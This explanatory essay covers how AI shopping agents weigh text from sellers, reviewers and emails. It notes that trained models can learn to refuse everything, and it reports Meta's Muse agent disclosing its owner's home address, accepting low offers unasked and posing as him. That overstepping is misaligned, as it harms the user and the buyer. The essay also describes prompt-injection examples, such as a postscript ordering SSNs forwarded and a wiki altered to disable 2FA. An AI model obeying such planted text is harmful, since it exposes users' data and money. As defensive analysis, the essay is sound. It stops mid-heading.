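# How AI agents acting for a user should read the intentions of third-party authors

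## The user, the agent and the authors it reads

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user, such as searching the web, filling in forms, answering messages and, if the user allows it, spending money. Most of what it reads comes from people and firms that do not work for the user. Some of them want to help their readers, many want to sell something, and a few want to steal. Human readers have always had to tell these apart, and psychologists have studied how they do it. Computer-security researchers have mostly studied the narrower case in which the author is an attacker. An agent that shops needs both bodies of work, because an ordinary seller is not attacking the user but is not on the user's side either.

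Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used laptop for at most $550. The agent finds one for $500 on a marketplace site, and the seller describes its condition as excellent. Owners of the same model have posted reviews below the listing. The agent asks the seller about the battery and gets a reply. Then an email arrives under the marketplace's name, with a link for confirming the payment. The user wrote none of this text, and the agent has to decide how to interpret it.

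Such purchases happen, though not often yet. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents had misread the shopper, which is a separate problem from misreading the seller. The article also mentions OpenAI's Wallet, a November 2026 product that lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets, much as in the laptop case. The sums remain small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure that agents placed $20 million in orders through the payment processor Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier.

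### One stream of text

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *AgenTEE* (2026), a paper on running agents securely, describes the surrounding program that keeps a record of the task, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model. In the laptop case, the model writes a search query, the program runs it and returns the text of a web page, and the model reads that text before writing the next step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) write in *The LLMbda Calculus* that agents plan, call tools, read untrusted data and act on the results.

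In a typical agent, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material into a single context window, the text that the model takes in at once. Markers label each part with a role, such as user or tool, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models also judge who is speaking by style and formatting. A person shopping for a friend is unlikely to confuse the friend's spending limit with a seller's sales pitch, because they hear the two from different people in different places, whereas an agent reads both in the same document.

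A *principal* is someone whose instructions the agent should act on, which here means the user and the business that deployed the agent, if there is one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses the word in the same way. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests the agent should only take into account, so an agent may have to be honest with a seller without having to obey him. Anyone else who wrote something the agent reads is a *third-party author*. The seller, the reviewers and whoever sent the email are all third-party authors, and another buyer's AI agent would be one too. The seller is also a *counterparty*, because the agent is negotiating with him.

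An author's *intention* is what he is trying to bring about by writing, including whether he means to help the reader or exploit him. An *incentive* is what the author gains if the reader believes the text or does as it suggests. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate factors in how far a listener should trust a speaker, and the laptop case shows why. The agent can usually work out the seller's incentive from the situation, since the seller gets $500 if the sale goes through and nothing if it does not. His intention is harder to infer, because a seller with the same $500 at stake might hide the cracked hinge, or might photograph it out of honesty or to avoid a return. An author can also have bad intentions without a financial incentive, as when a reviewer with no money at stake writes out of spite.

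### Instructions, claims, offers and traces

Suppose the seller replies about the battery, "It's at 90%, barely used. I can do $480 if you pay today. Send it by bank transfer, the site checkout is broken." This message contains factual claims, an offer and a request, and the agent will make mistakes if it treats them all the same way.

The battery figure is a *claim* that may be true or false. The agent should decide how much to adjust its estimate of the battery based on who made the claim and why.

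"Send it by bank transfer" is an *instruction*, so the agent should first consider whether its author has the authority to give it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, distinguishes assertions from requests by the kind of authority the speaker claims. Someone who makes an assertion typically claims to know enough about the facts to be believed, while someone who makes a request claims enough practical or moral authority for the hearer to comply. A speaker can have the first kind of authority without the second. If the seller were a battery engineer, the agent would have good reason to believe what he said about the battery, but he still could not tell it how to spend the user's money. The agent can still learn from the instruction without obeying it. The seller's stated reason, a broken checkout, is a claim the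 agent can test by trying the checkout. His wish to be paid off the site is also informative, because he may be avoiding a fee or the refund rules.

The $480 is an *offer*. The seller proposes to bind himself, which changes what the agent can do. It can now buy the laptop today for $480, where before it could buy it for $500. To assess the offer, the agent compares the price with those of other laptops on sale and with the prospects of waiting. Comparing it with the $550 limit isn't enough, because the limit is the most the user will pay and is no guide to what this laptop is worth. The only thing the agent has to decide whether to believe is that the seller will deliver what he has promised.

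The agent also reads information that nobody addressed to it. Suppose the site keeps a price history, and the seller first listed the laptop five weeks ago at $620, then cut it to $560 and later to $500. This history is a *trace*, something an author left behind without aiming to persuade. Wu and colleagues distinguish information that someone communicates deliberately, such as an online promotion for a company's stock, from information that an observer comes across, such as a diary entry. The philosopher Paul Grice drew a related contrast between telling and showing, which Sperber and colleagues illustrate with a seashell. If a man says he has a seashell in his pocket, a listener has to take his word for it, unless he opens the pocket and shows the shell. The price cuts are closer to showing. They suggest that no buyer turned up at $560 and that the seller might take less than $500, and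 the agent can infer both without trusting the seller.

A trace is good evidence only if nobody produced it for show. A seller who learns that agents read price histories can list a laptop at $900 for a day and then "cut" it to $500, which makes the history an advertisement. The same kind of information can therefore change from a trace to a claim over time, so the agent has to ask whether the author expected anyone to draw conclusions from it.

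### Whether the author knows, and whether the author would tell

Sperber and colleagues say that for an informant's claims to be reliable, she must be competent, meaning that she has real information on the matter, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, people can generally trust a woman called Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, because her reasons for speaking have changed even though her knowledge hasn't.

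The laptop's seller is in Joan's position. After two years with the machine, he knows its battery better than anyone else, but he gains by overstating its condition. Most reviewers have no stake in this sale, but they have never used this particular laptop, and someone who wrote a review after two weeks' use cannot say how the battery holds up in its third year. A reviewer who earns commission on purchases could have both a reason to exaggerate and too little knowledge of the battery.

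The two weaknesses also call for different remedies. Honest mistakes tend to scatter, some too high and some too low, so an agent can partly cancel them out by averaging twenty amateur reviews. This works less well when the amateurs all make the same mistake, for instance by judging a laptop in its first week. Errors that come from self-interest lean in one direction, so the average of twenty sellers' opinions of their own laptops will look reliable but be too high. A source with different interests helps correct for this, as does evidence that the interested party could not easily distort.

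Children seem to pick up the parts of this skill at different ages. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, tested three- to five-year-olds. The three-year-olds already preferred a benevolent speaker's testimony to a malevolent speaker's. Children did not show until four that they understood a statement to be false when it came from someone the experimenters had described as a liar. The ability to recognise a lie from a speaker with a declared intention to deceive also emerged at around four, and kept improving through the fifth and sixth years. Preferring a benevolent speaker is therefore a cruder ability than working out what a deceiver's words imply, and a reader could have the first without much of the second.

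### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues' general term for this is *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mental mechanisms that they claim humans have for dealing with the risk that others will misinform them. They write that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and that ordinary trust depends on it. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust strangers not to bump into them because everyone casually watches where others are going and pays closer attention when somebody lurches.

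A reader can be vigilant only if they can understand a statement without accepting it. To understand "barely used", a reader has to work out what would follow if it were true, for instance that the battery has gone through few charging cycles. Sperber and colleagues call this a tentative stance of trust, and it doesn't commit the reader to believing the statement.

Psychologists have disputed whether people really hold back in this way. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues discuss, Daniel Gilbert's group showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggests that people believe a statement first and doubt it only afterwards. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna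 is. Uri Hasson and two colleagues ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues conclude that vigilance takes effort and that people make little of that effort when a statement doesn't matter to them. That seems the better reading of the two results, although it doesn't explain how a reader knows in advance which statements will matter.

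In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013), Sperber defended the 2010 account against Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned its basic tenets. Sperber holds that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. If he is right, sellers who learn that shopping agents accept any battery figure will have one less reason to give the correct one.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a language model. The two conditions on a reliable informant hold for any reader, but the claim that readers come equipped to apply them is about human minds and their evolutionary history. Whether models do anything similar has to be tested by experiment. The survey also found that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even with training and even when the liar is three years old, so an agent probably loses very little by never seeing the seller's face.

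### Disguised and mixed authorship

Everything so far assumes that the reader knows who wrote the text. The email about the payment could be worded identically whether it came from the real marketplace or from a thief who typed the marketplace's name into the sender line. But the marketplace would know whether a payment needed confirming and would have little reason to lie about it, while the thief would know nothing about the payment and would have every reason to lie.

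A message can also come from a person's genuine account without that person having written it. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, but Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the buyer's side from the *Guardian*. The buyer, who had come with his wife and daughter to collect a keyboard, texted from outside the building and received the reply "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes. He told the *Guardian* that he had thought he was speaking to Robb the whole time.

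Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treats the case as a warning about privacy, but it is just as useful as a lesson in reading messages. "Yep I'm here!" would have been almost conclusive if Robb had written it, since he would know whether he was at home. A program wrote it, so it was no evidence that he was there, and the buyer had no way to tell. The buyer may also never have had an offer that the owner would honor. Robb said that Muse had accepted low offers without asking him, though Sood notes that it remained unclear whether the agent had exceeded its permissions. An agent shopping for a laptop should likewise treat "the seller wrote this" as a guess that is usually right.

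A single page can pose the opposite problem, because it may have several authors. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) divides a web page's content by whether the site's owner can vouch for it. Navigation and official product descriptions are trusted, while reviews, comments and listings gathered from third parties are untrusted, wherever they came from. On a marketplace for used goods, the untrusted content includes the most important text, the seller's description. The laptop's page might contain the site's wording on refunds, the seller's description and photographs, reviewers' opinions and an advertiser's banner for a rival model, all in the same typeface.

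The division assumes that the site's owner is honest, which suits the paper's purpose of stopping attackers from hijacking an agent. That assumption is too generous when the agent is deciding what to believe. A marketplace that takes a commission earns money from each sale, and it can encourage sales without planting anything malicious, for example by showing the most flattering reviews first. If the site vouches for a sentence, the agent knows whom to hold responsible for it, but it still has to ask what that author knows and stands to gain.

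With the listing, the reviews, the reply and the email all in its context window, the agent has to decide what to obey, what to believe and what to do. The seller's honesty makes no difference to whether the agent should obey the bank-transfer line. It does matter to whether the agent should believe the battery figure, and the agent can use a Bayesian model of the seller's motives to estimate how far to discount it. Whether to pay $480 today, bargain or keep looking depends on the user's needs as well as the seller's truthfulness, so the agent may believe everything the seller wrote and still do better to buy a different laptop.

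## Instructions from people the agent does not work for

The user wrote, "Buy me a used laptop for at most $550." The seller wrote, "Send it by bank transfer." Both instructions end up in the agent's context window, but the agent should carry out only the user's, because the right to direct an agent belongs to its principals. The user pays for the laptop and lives with the result, and the business that deployed the agent is responsible for how it behaves. Nobody becomes a principal by writing something the agent happens to read. The user sent the agent to the listing to learn about the laptop and never put the seller in charge of the purchase. An instruction in a listing, a review or an email therefore creates no duty to comply, though it is still evidence about its author.

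The agent can still do what an outside text recommends if the user's own interests give it a reason. Suppose the seller writes in the listing, "Check the serial number with the manufacturer before you buy." The agent should probably check, because a stolen laptop could cause the user a lot of trouble, and checking would be a good idea even if nobody had suggested it. But the agent has no reason to pay by bank transfer apart from the seller's wish, and the user could lose the marketplace's refund protection by paying that way.

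### How Anthropic and OpenAI state the rule

Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) lists three kinds of input that do not come from a principal. *Non-principal humans* include the other party when Claude translates for someone. *Non-principal agents* include an AI system negotiating for the other side, which could be another copy of Claude. *Conversational inputs* are documents, search results and tool outputs, whether the user supplied them or Claude fetched them. Claude should treat any instructions in these inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take their presence into account when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance.

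The same rule applies when copies of Claude work together. The copy that assigns tasks is the principal of the copies that receive them, but it treats what they send back as conversational input. If one of them reads the listing and reports, "Pay by bank transfer," the seller's instruction has no more authority than it had in the listing.

Askell and colleagues also allow Claude to be less wary of requests to be more cautious. Suppose a user's message contains a passage, supposedly from the operator (the business that deployed Claude), telling Claude not to curse. Claude can comply because it would do so if the user asked. An agent could similarly follow a marketplace banner that reads "never pay outside our checkout." But a rival seller could post a false warning about the $500 laptop, and an agent that heeded every warning would make the user miss a good deal.

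OpenAI (2025) reaches a similar rule by ranking instructions. Its *Model Spec*, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 version, the levels from highest to lowest are root (fixed rules that nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline (defaults that context can override). "No Authority" ranks below them all and covers tool outputs, quoted or untrusted text, images, and the model's own earlier messages.

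The model is supposed to collect candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any candidate that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. The seller's text never becomes a candidate, however urgently he words it. The model's own messages also rank low, so an agent that wrote "next step: pay by transfer" while reading the listing should not later treat that note as an order.

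Since its first version in 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec has told models to treat instructions in quoted text and tool outputs as information. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, a review of that version, gives the chain of command as platform, developer, user, tool, so tools were then at the bottom of the chain instead of outside it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update clarified that a relevant tool output can sometimes carry implicit authority, if that fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects.

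The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", but he also found that manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. The 2025 version had mentioned it only as one of several ways a model might come to pursue the wrong goal. OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

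Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports a further addition to the Spec, under which preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. An agent that has noticed the user's taste for expensive laptops must still keep to the user's $550 limit. Cornelißen also notes that the Spec describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI says its models do not yet fully achieve.

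### Training a model to rank its instructions

Models learn the ranking largely through examples. Developers write conversations in which a higher-ranked message conflicts with a lower-ranked one, let the model respond, and reward it when it follows the higher one. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 paper and training dataset from OpenAI (IH stands for "instruction hierarchy"), describes how this can go wrong. A model may fail because the task was too hard, and the penalty then teaches it nothing about ranking. If another model grades the answers, it may misjudge subtle conflicts. The model may also learn to refuse everything, which earns a good score because a model that refuses never obeys an attacker.

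The researchers therefore used tasks that were easy apart from the conflict between instructions and that a short program could grade. They also varied the tasks so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. In a typical task, the model has a higher-ranked instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" and a lower-ranked message designed to make it say something else. The researchers generated new adversarial messages throughout training so that the model could not memorise a fixed set. After this training, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged about 94% on 16 tests of instruction ranking, up from about 84%. Some of those tests were unlike the training tasks, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to answer "yes" or "no".

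Training on clear conflicts teaches a model which message to follow, but a shopping agent needs more than this, because most of the outside instructions it meets do not conflict with anything the user said. The user never mentioned bank transfers, for example. Such training gives much less guidance on which of a website's many instructions the user would be happy for the agent to follow.

### Prompt injection as impersonation

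*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its principal. For example, a seller might hide a sentence in a listing that the agent takes for the user's approval of a bank transfer. A seller who openly asks for the transfer may be a cheat, but he isn't injecting anything, because the agent can see whose request it is. Prompt injection is possible because models judge who is speaking partly by style and formatting, as Edelman and colleagues found.

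Such attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker gets many tries. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of strong attacks built by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. When the attacker had ten attempts, at least one succeeded in about a third of cases, and with a hundred attempts this rose to about 63%. In Anthropic's own tests of the same model as a browser agent with extra safeguards, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. Anthropic has since replaced that model, so the rates for current agents may be quite different. Repeated attempts are likely to matter for any model that isn't perfect, because an attacker can post many versions of a text or test them first on their own copy of the agent.

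It therefore makes sense to enforce some limits outside the model. OpenAI proposes that the agent and the user agree on a scope of autonomy and record it in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools and the maximum cost. If the payment software rejects any amount over $550 and any payee outside the marketplace's checkout, a model deceived by a forged instruction still can't make the transfer, although it could buy a bad laptop within those limits.

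### When the user's goal lends authority to someone else's text

One objection is that the rule is too blunt, because agents often have to follow strangers' instructions to get things done. Suppose the laptop arrives with a cracked hinge and the user says, "Get my money back." The marketplace's return form requires the buyer to upload a photograph, choose a reason from a list and post the laptop within 14 days. The user wrote none of these instructions, but an agent that treated them only as information and did not act on them would not get the refund.

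The user delegates some authority by setting the goal. If a marketplace pays refunds only to buyers who complete a form, a user who asks the agent to get a refund is also asking it to complete the form. OpenAI makes a similar argument about programming. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, which explains how to work on the code, even if they never mention the file.

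OpenAI gives a rough test for the limits of this kind of delegation. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, and follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk. If the user might intend an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and say so prominently in its final answer.

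The agent may need every part of this test to fill in the return form. It should upload a photograph of the hinge, which is clearly part of getting a refund, but leave the box for the marketplace's newsletter empty, because signing up isn't. The form may also include an instruction to erase the laptop before posting it. That is a normal request, but erasing the laptop would destroy any files the user has saved there, so the agent should ask first. If none of the listed reasons quite fits a cracked hinge, the agent can choose "arrived damaged" and tell the user.

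An instruction can be relevant to the goal and still be a bad idea to follow. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and the model finds a web page that offers an instant check. The page tells visitors to put their social security number and income into a web address. Doing so might answer the question, but it could hand the user's details to a stranger, and the model can find the rules on an official site. Checking only for relevance is weak protection, because a competent thief will make his instruction look like the next step of the task, as in the email about confirming the laptop payment.

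#### A page that changed after the user approved it

The case is harder when the user has explicitly delegated authority. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has since altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The model should stop and ask whether the user meant these instructions.

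The best explanation is that the user delegated authority to the IT department and pointed to the page only as the place to find its instructions. The attacker doesn't gain that authority by editing the page. The user also approved the page based on what they believed it contained, and would presumably withdraw that approval if they saw the new text.

This example is easy in one respect, since hardly any IT department would make the request on the altered page. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. The wiki example is older but has the same weakness. A careful attacker would make a less noticeable change, such as replacing the return address on the marketplace's form with his own. Nothing about the new address would look strange, and the user would send him the laptop.

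The agent in an example Cornelißen reports from the new Spec handles this better. It pays a user's bills automatically, but asks before paying if a payee's bank details have changed. It asks because the details have changed and a wrong payment could be expensive, even if it doesn't find the new details suspicious. The same policy would catch a changed return address if the agent had a record of the old one.

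#### Whose request is at the end of the email?

Pasted text raises a different problem because it arrives inside the user's message. Suppose the user asks, "What do you think of this?" and pastes in an email from the seller. The message ends with the line "Please reply with the delivery address." The seller most likely wrote that line, but the user may have typed it below the email as a request to the agent.

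When a user pastes outside text without quotation marks, OpenAI tells the model to work out as best it can where that text begins and ends, and to treat it as if the user had quoted it. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text includes a postscript with instructions to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the postscript and ask whether the user really wants those instructions followed.

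The same approach works for the seller's email. The agent can give its opinion of the offer immediately and ask the user before sharing the address. Answering takes a few seconds, but the user can't take back a home address once the seller has it, as Matt Robb learned when Meta's Muse gave his to a buyer. But an agent can't ask about everything. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving every request. In that case, asking about the address would not protect the user.

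#### Delegating part of a decision

A principal can also delegate authority over one matter and keep the rest. In another example from OpenAI, a developer gives a customer-service model a customer's written preferences and tells it to use them for style only. In them, the customer asks the model to end each reply with a particular thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the thank-you and refuse the discount. Similarly, a user buying a laptop might tell the agent, "Let the seller choose the pickup time." The seller could then move the pickup to Saturday, but not raise the price.

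People can't pass on more authority than they have. Askell and colleagues say a business that deploys Claude can give its users as much trust as it has itself, but no more. By the same logic, a user who can't change the marketplace's rules can't give the seller that power by telling the agent to "do whatever the seller says."

Delegation answers the objection well for steps that are minor or easy to undo. It helps less with major or irreversible steps, because the agent usually has to go back to the user, much as it would under the blunt rule. That seems acceptable, since most steps in a return form are minor and the user would probably want to hear about the others.

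### Text that gives no orders

An agent could apply all of this perfectly and still buy the wrong laptop. The seller might add the sentence "Rival shops are under investigation" to his listing. It contains no instruction and does not pretend to come from the user. But an agent that obeys only the user may still believe it, drop three better offers and pay the full $500.

In one of OpenAI's own examples, a developer asks the model to decide whether a comment on a blog post is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and assures any language model reading it that the comment is relevant and "definitely not spam". OpenAI presents this as a case of malicious instructions, but the assurance is a claim, which the model could accept without following an order. The model should answer that the comment is spam. To do so, it has to notice that the commenter wants a particular verdict and that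 honest commenters rarely address spam filters.

The line about rival shops is harder to assess. It could be true, and if it is, the user would want to know. But the seller gains if the agent believes it, and he gives no source. The agent could look for a report of the investigation from someone with nothing to sell, but it can't check every sentence on every page it reads, so it needs some idea of how much to discount a claim it hasn't checked. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to show "appropriate skepticism" toward unreliable websites, and leave Claude to judge how much is appropriate.

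## Discounting a claim by its author's motives

How much a reader should discount an unchecked claim depends largely on what the author gains if she believes it and how much he cares what happens to her. Most people trust a friend who praises a laptop more than a salesman who praises it in the same words. Psychologists use the term *motivational vigilance* for adjusting belief in a claim to its author's intentions and incentives. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) proposed equations for how large the adjustment should be, and Wu and colleagues later used them as a standard for testing language models.

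### From helpful speakers to mixed motives

The equations build on the *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) framework. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), speakers and listeners in RSA models reason about each other's reasoning about what words literally mean.

Suppose a man is equally likely to own a dog or an elephant, and can say "my pet barks" or "my pet is a mammal". A literal listener who hears "mammal" learns nothing about which he owns, because both animals are mammals. A dog owner who wants to be understood will usually say "barks", and in a simple version of the model he does so two times in three. An elephant owner can truthfully say only "mammal". A listener who takes this into account and hears "mammal" should think an elephant three times as likely as a dog, because an elephant owner always says it and a dog owner says it a third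 of the time.

The listener can draw this conclusion only because the speaker is trying to inform her. Oktar and colleagues point out that standard RSA models treat speakers as fully cooperative, while models of deception treat them as pure adversaries. A laptop seller is usually neither. They therefore started from a version of RSA in which the speaker tries to influence what the listener does, and let him care about both her outcome and his own:

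joint reward = λ × reader's reward + (1 − λ) × author's reward

The *benevolence weight* λ (lambda) runs from 0, for an author who cares only about himself, to 1, for one who cares only about the reader. The author's reward and the reader's reward are what each of them gets if the reader takes a particular action, such as buying the laptop.

The author then chooses a message. He imagines a literal reader who takes his words at face value, and he tends to pick the message that would lead her to the action with the highest joint reward:

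P(message) ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward after the message)

Here exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability that the author picks a given message is the quantity to the right of ∝ for that message, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the messages. The choice sensitivity β sets how reliably he picks the better message, and at β = 0 he chooses at random.

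The real reader is more careful than the one he imagines. She asks how likely he would have been to send this message if the laptop were good, and how likely if it were bad, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(reader's reward | message) ∝ P(message | both rewards, λ) × P(reader's reward) × P(author's reward) × P(λ)

The last three terms are what she believed before reading. If she is unsure about the author's payment or his benevolence, she adds up the results for each possibility, weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

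### A recommendation with a commission

Suppose the $500 laptop is equally likely to be good or bad. Buying it is worth +1 to the user if it is good and −1 if it is bad. A reviewer can write "buy it" or "skip it", and expects the reader to do as he says. He earns a commission worth 1 if the user buys the laptop, and both get 0 if the user skips it. We assume β is 2.

A benevolent reviewer with λ = 0.9 gets a joint reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 for recommending the laptop if it is good. He therefore recommends it with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, where the 1 in the denominator is exp(0), for the message "skip it". If the laptop is bad, the reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and the probability falls to exp(−1.6) / (exp(−1.6) + 1) = 0.20 / 1.20, or 17%. An agent that reads "buy it" should raise its belief that the laptop is good from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.17),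 about 84%.

For a selfish reviewer with λ = 0.1, recommending a good laptop is still worth 1, so he does it 88% of the time. But recommending a bad one is worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so he does that 83% of the time. The agent's belief that the laptop is good rises only to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.83), about 51%. The table also shows both reviewers without a commission.

| λ | Commission | Recommends a good laptop | Recommends a bad laptop | Belief after "buy it" |
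|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 88% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 88% | 83% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |

The commission makes the recommendation weaker evidence that the laptop is good, an effect statisticians call *explaining away*. Oktar and colleagues give the example of someone who sees water on a window and then notices that the sprinkler is on. Rain becomes less likely because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Similarly, a commission gives the reviewer a reason to recommend the laptop whether or not it is good.

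Benevolence matters much more than the commission in this example, partly because the commission is no bigger than what the user stands to gain or lose. If the commission were ten times as big, even the benevolent reviewer's recommendation would raise belief only to 64%. The selfish reviewer's advice is poor even without a commission, because although he then has no reason to mislead anyone, he cares so little about the result that he hardly bothers to choose.

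The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows whether the laptop is good. Sperber and colleagues treat competence as a separate condition for reliability, and it can matter as much as motive. If the benevolent, unpaid reviewer misjudged one laptop in four without realising it, his recommendation would raise belief to 68% instead of 86%.

### How closely people follow the model

Oktar and colleagues first compared the model's predictions with the judgements of 77 adults in the United States. Participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They rated the card more highly when they thought the recommender more altruistic, and less highly as the bonus grew. The bonus lowered their ratings less when the recommender seemed altruistic, as the model predicts.

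A longer paper on the model, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, reports two larger experiments. In the first, 626 participants judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. Each participant considered all 16 combinations of four advisers and four incentives, and rated how much each adviser cared about them and how much the payment would matter to that adviser. The researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model. The model's average predictions for the 16 combinations correlated with participants' average answers at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The mean correlation for individual participants was 0.60.

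These figures are less impressive than they look, because a much cruder rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, did about as well. The rule and the Bayesian model each explained about 32% of the variation in individual answers, and a statistical test that penalises complicated models favoured the rule. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how much less a given payment would hurt trust in a friend than in a stranger.

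The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 participants, in which the adviser's reward and the reader's reward rose together. In the credit card case, for example, the two people split the referral bonus. The crude rule still predicts that a bigger bonus will reduce trust, while the Bayesian model predicts an increase. Trust increased, and the Bayesian model's correlation with the average answers was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the crude rule's correlations were all negative.

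A payment can make advice more credible, as the laptop example shows. Suppose the selfish reviewer earns his commission only if the laptop is good, perhaps because the shop cancels it when a buyer returns the machine. He would then earn nothing by recommending a bad laptop, so "buy it" would raise the agent's belief to 66%, compared with 51% for an unconditional commission and 55% for no commission. An agent that distrusted every paid recommendation would wrongly trust this one less than an unpaid one.

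The second experiment is good evidence that people can reason about shared incentives, but weaker evidence that they notice them on their own, because the researchers explained the arrangement, corrected participants who misunderstood it and excluded 83 who did not grasp it. The researchers also concede that people might switch between crude rules, trusting paid advice less in one setting and more in another, but people would still have to understand the incentives to know which rule to use.

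Both experiments used imagined advisers. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan (2024) found a similar pattern in a task with real advice. A competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and made people rely less on the advice they received. But people reason less well about some kinds of source. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess a rectangle's size and position from clues, and found limits in how well they reasoned about random and deliberately misleading clues. *Under the Influence* (2026) still cites the Oktar model as the best match for people's vigilant inferences. The model is probably more useful to an agent as a guide to what a careful reader should do than as a description of what people always do.

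### What an interested author can still tell the reader

If the reviewer is completely selfish (λ = 0), he is equally likely to recommend a good laptop and a bad one, so the agent's belief that the laptop is good stays at 50%. An agent that distrusts a seller should therefore ignore his praise rather than treat it as evidence against the laptop. Belief should fall only if the author gains more from selling bad laptops than good ones, for instance if a shop pays its staff extra to clear faulty stock.

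Participants in the 77-person study went further and rated the card below neutral when a stranger recommended it. They may have assumed that card companies pay the largest bonuses to promote their worst cards, in which case their suspicion was reasonable.

Even an exaggerated claim usually contains some information. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalises a rule that the historian Baruch Halpern uses to interpret the boasts of ancient kings. A king could not invent a campaign that his audience knew had never happened, but he could exaggerate a real one. Halpern therefore asks what is the least the king could have done and still made the claim. "I conquered Egypt" might mean that his men had raided a border post.

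An agent can read "excellent condition" in the same way. The buyer will open the box and may be able to return the laptop, so the seller is unlikely to write this about a machine that doesn't start, but he might easily write it about one with a worn battery. In the Oktar model, only concern for the reader limits what an author says. The rule adds a second limit, the risk of being contradicted. It is less useful when nobody can contradict the author, as when the seller says he never dropped the laptop.

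#### Claims against interest

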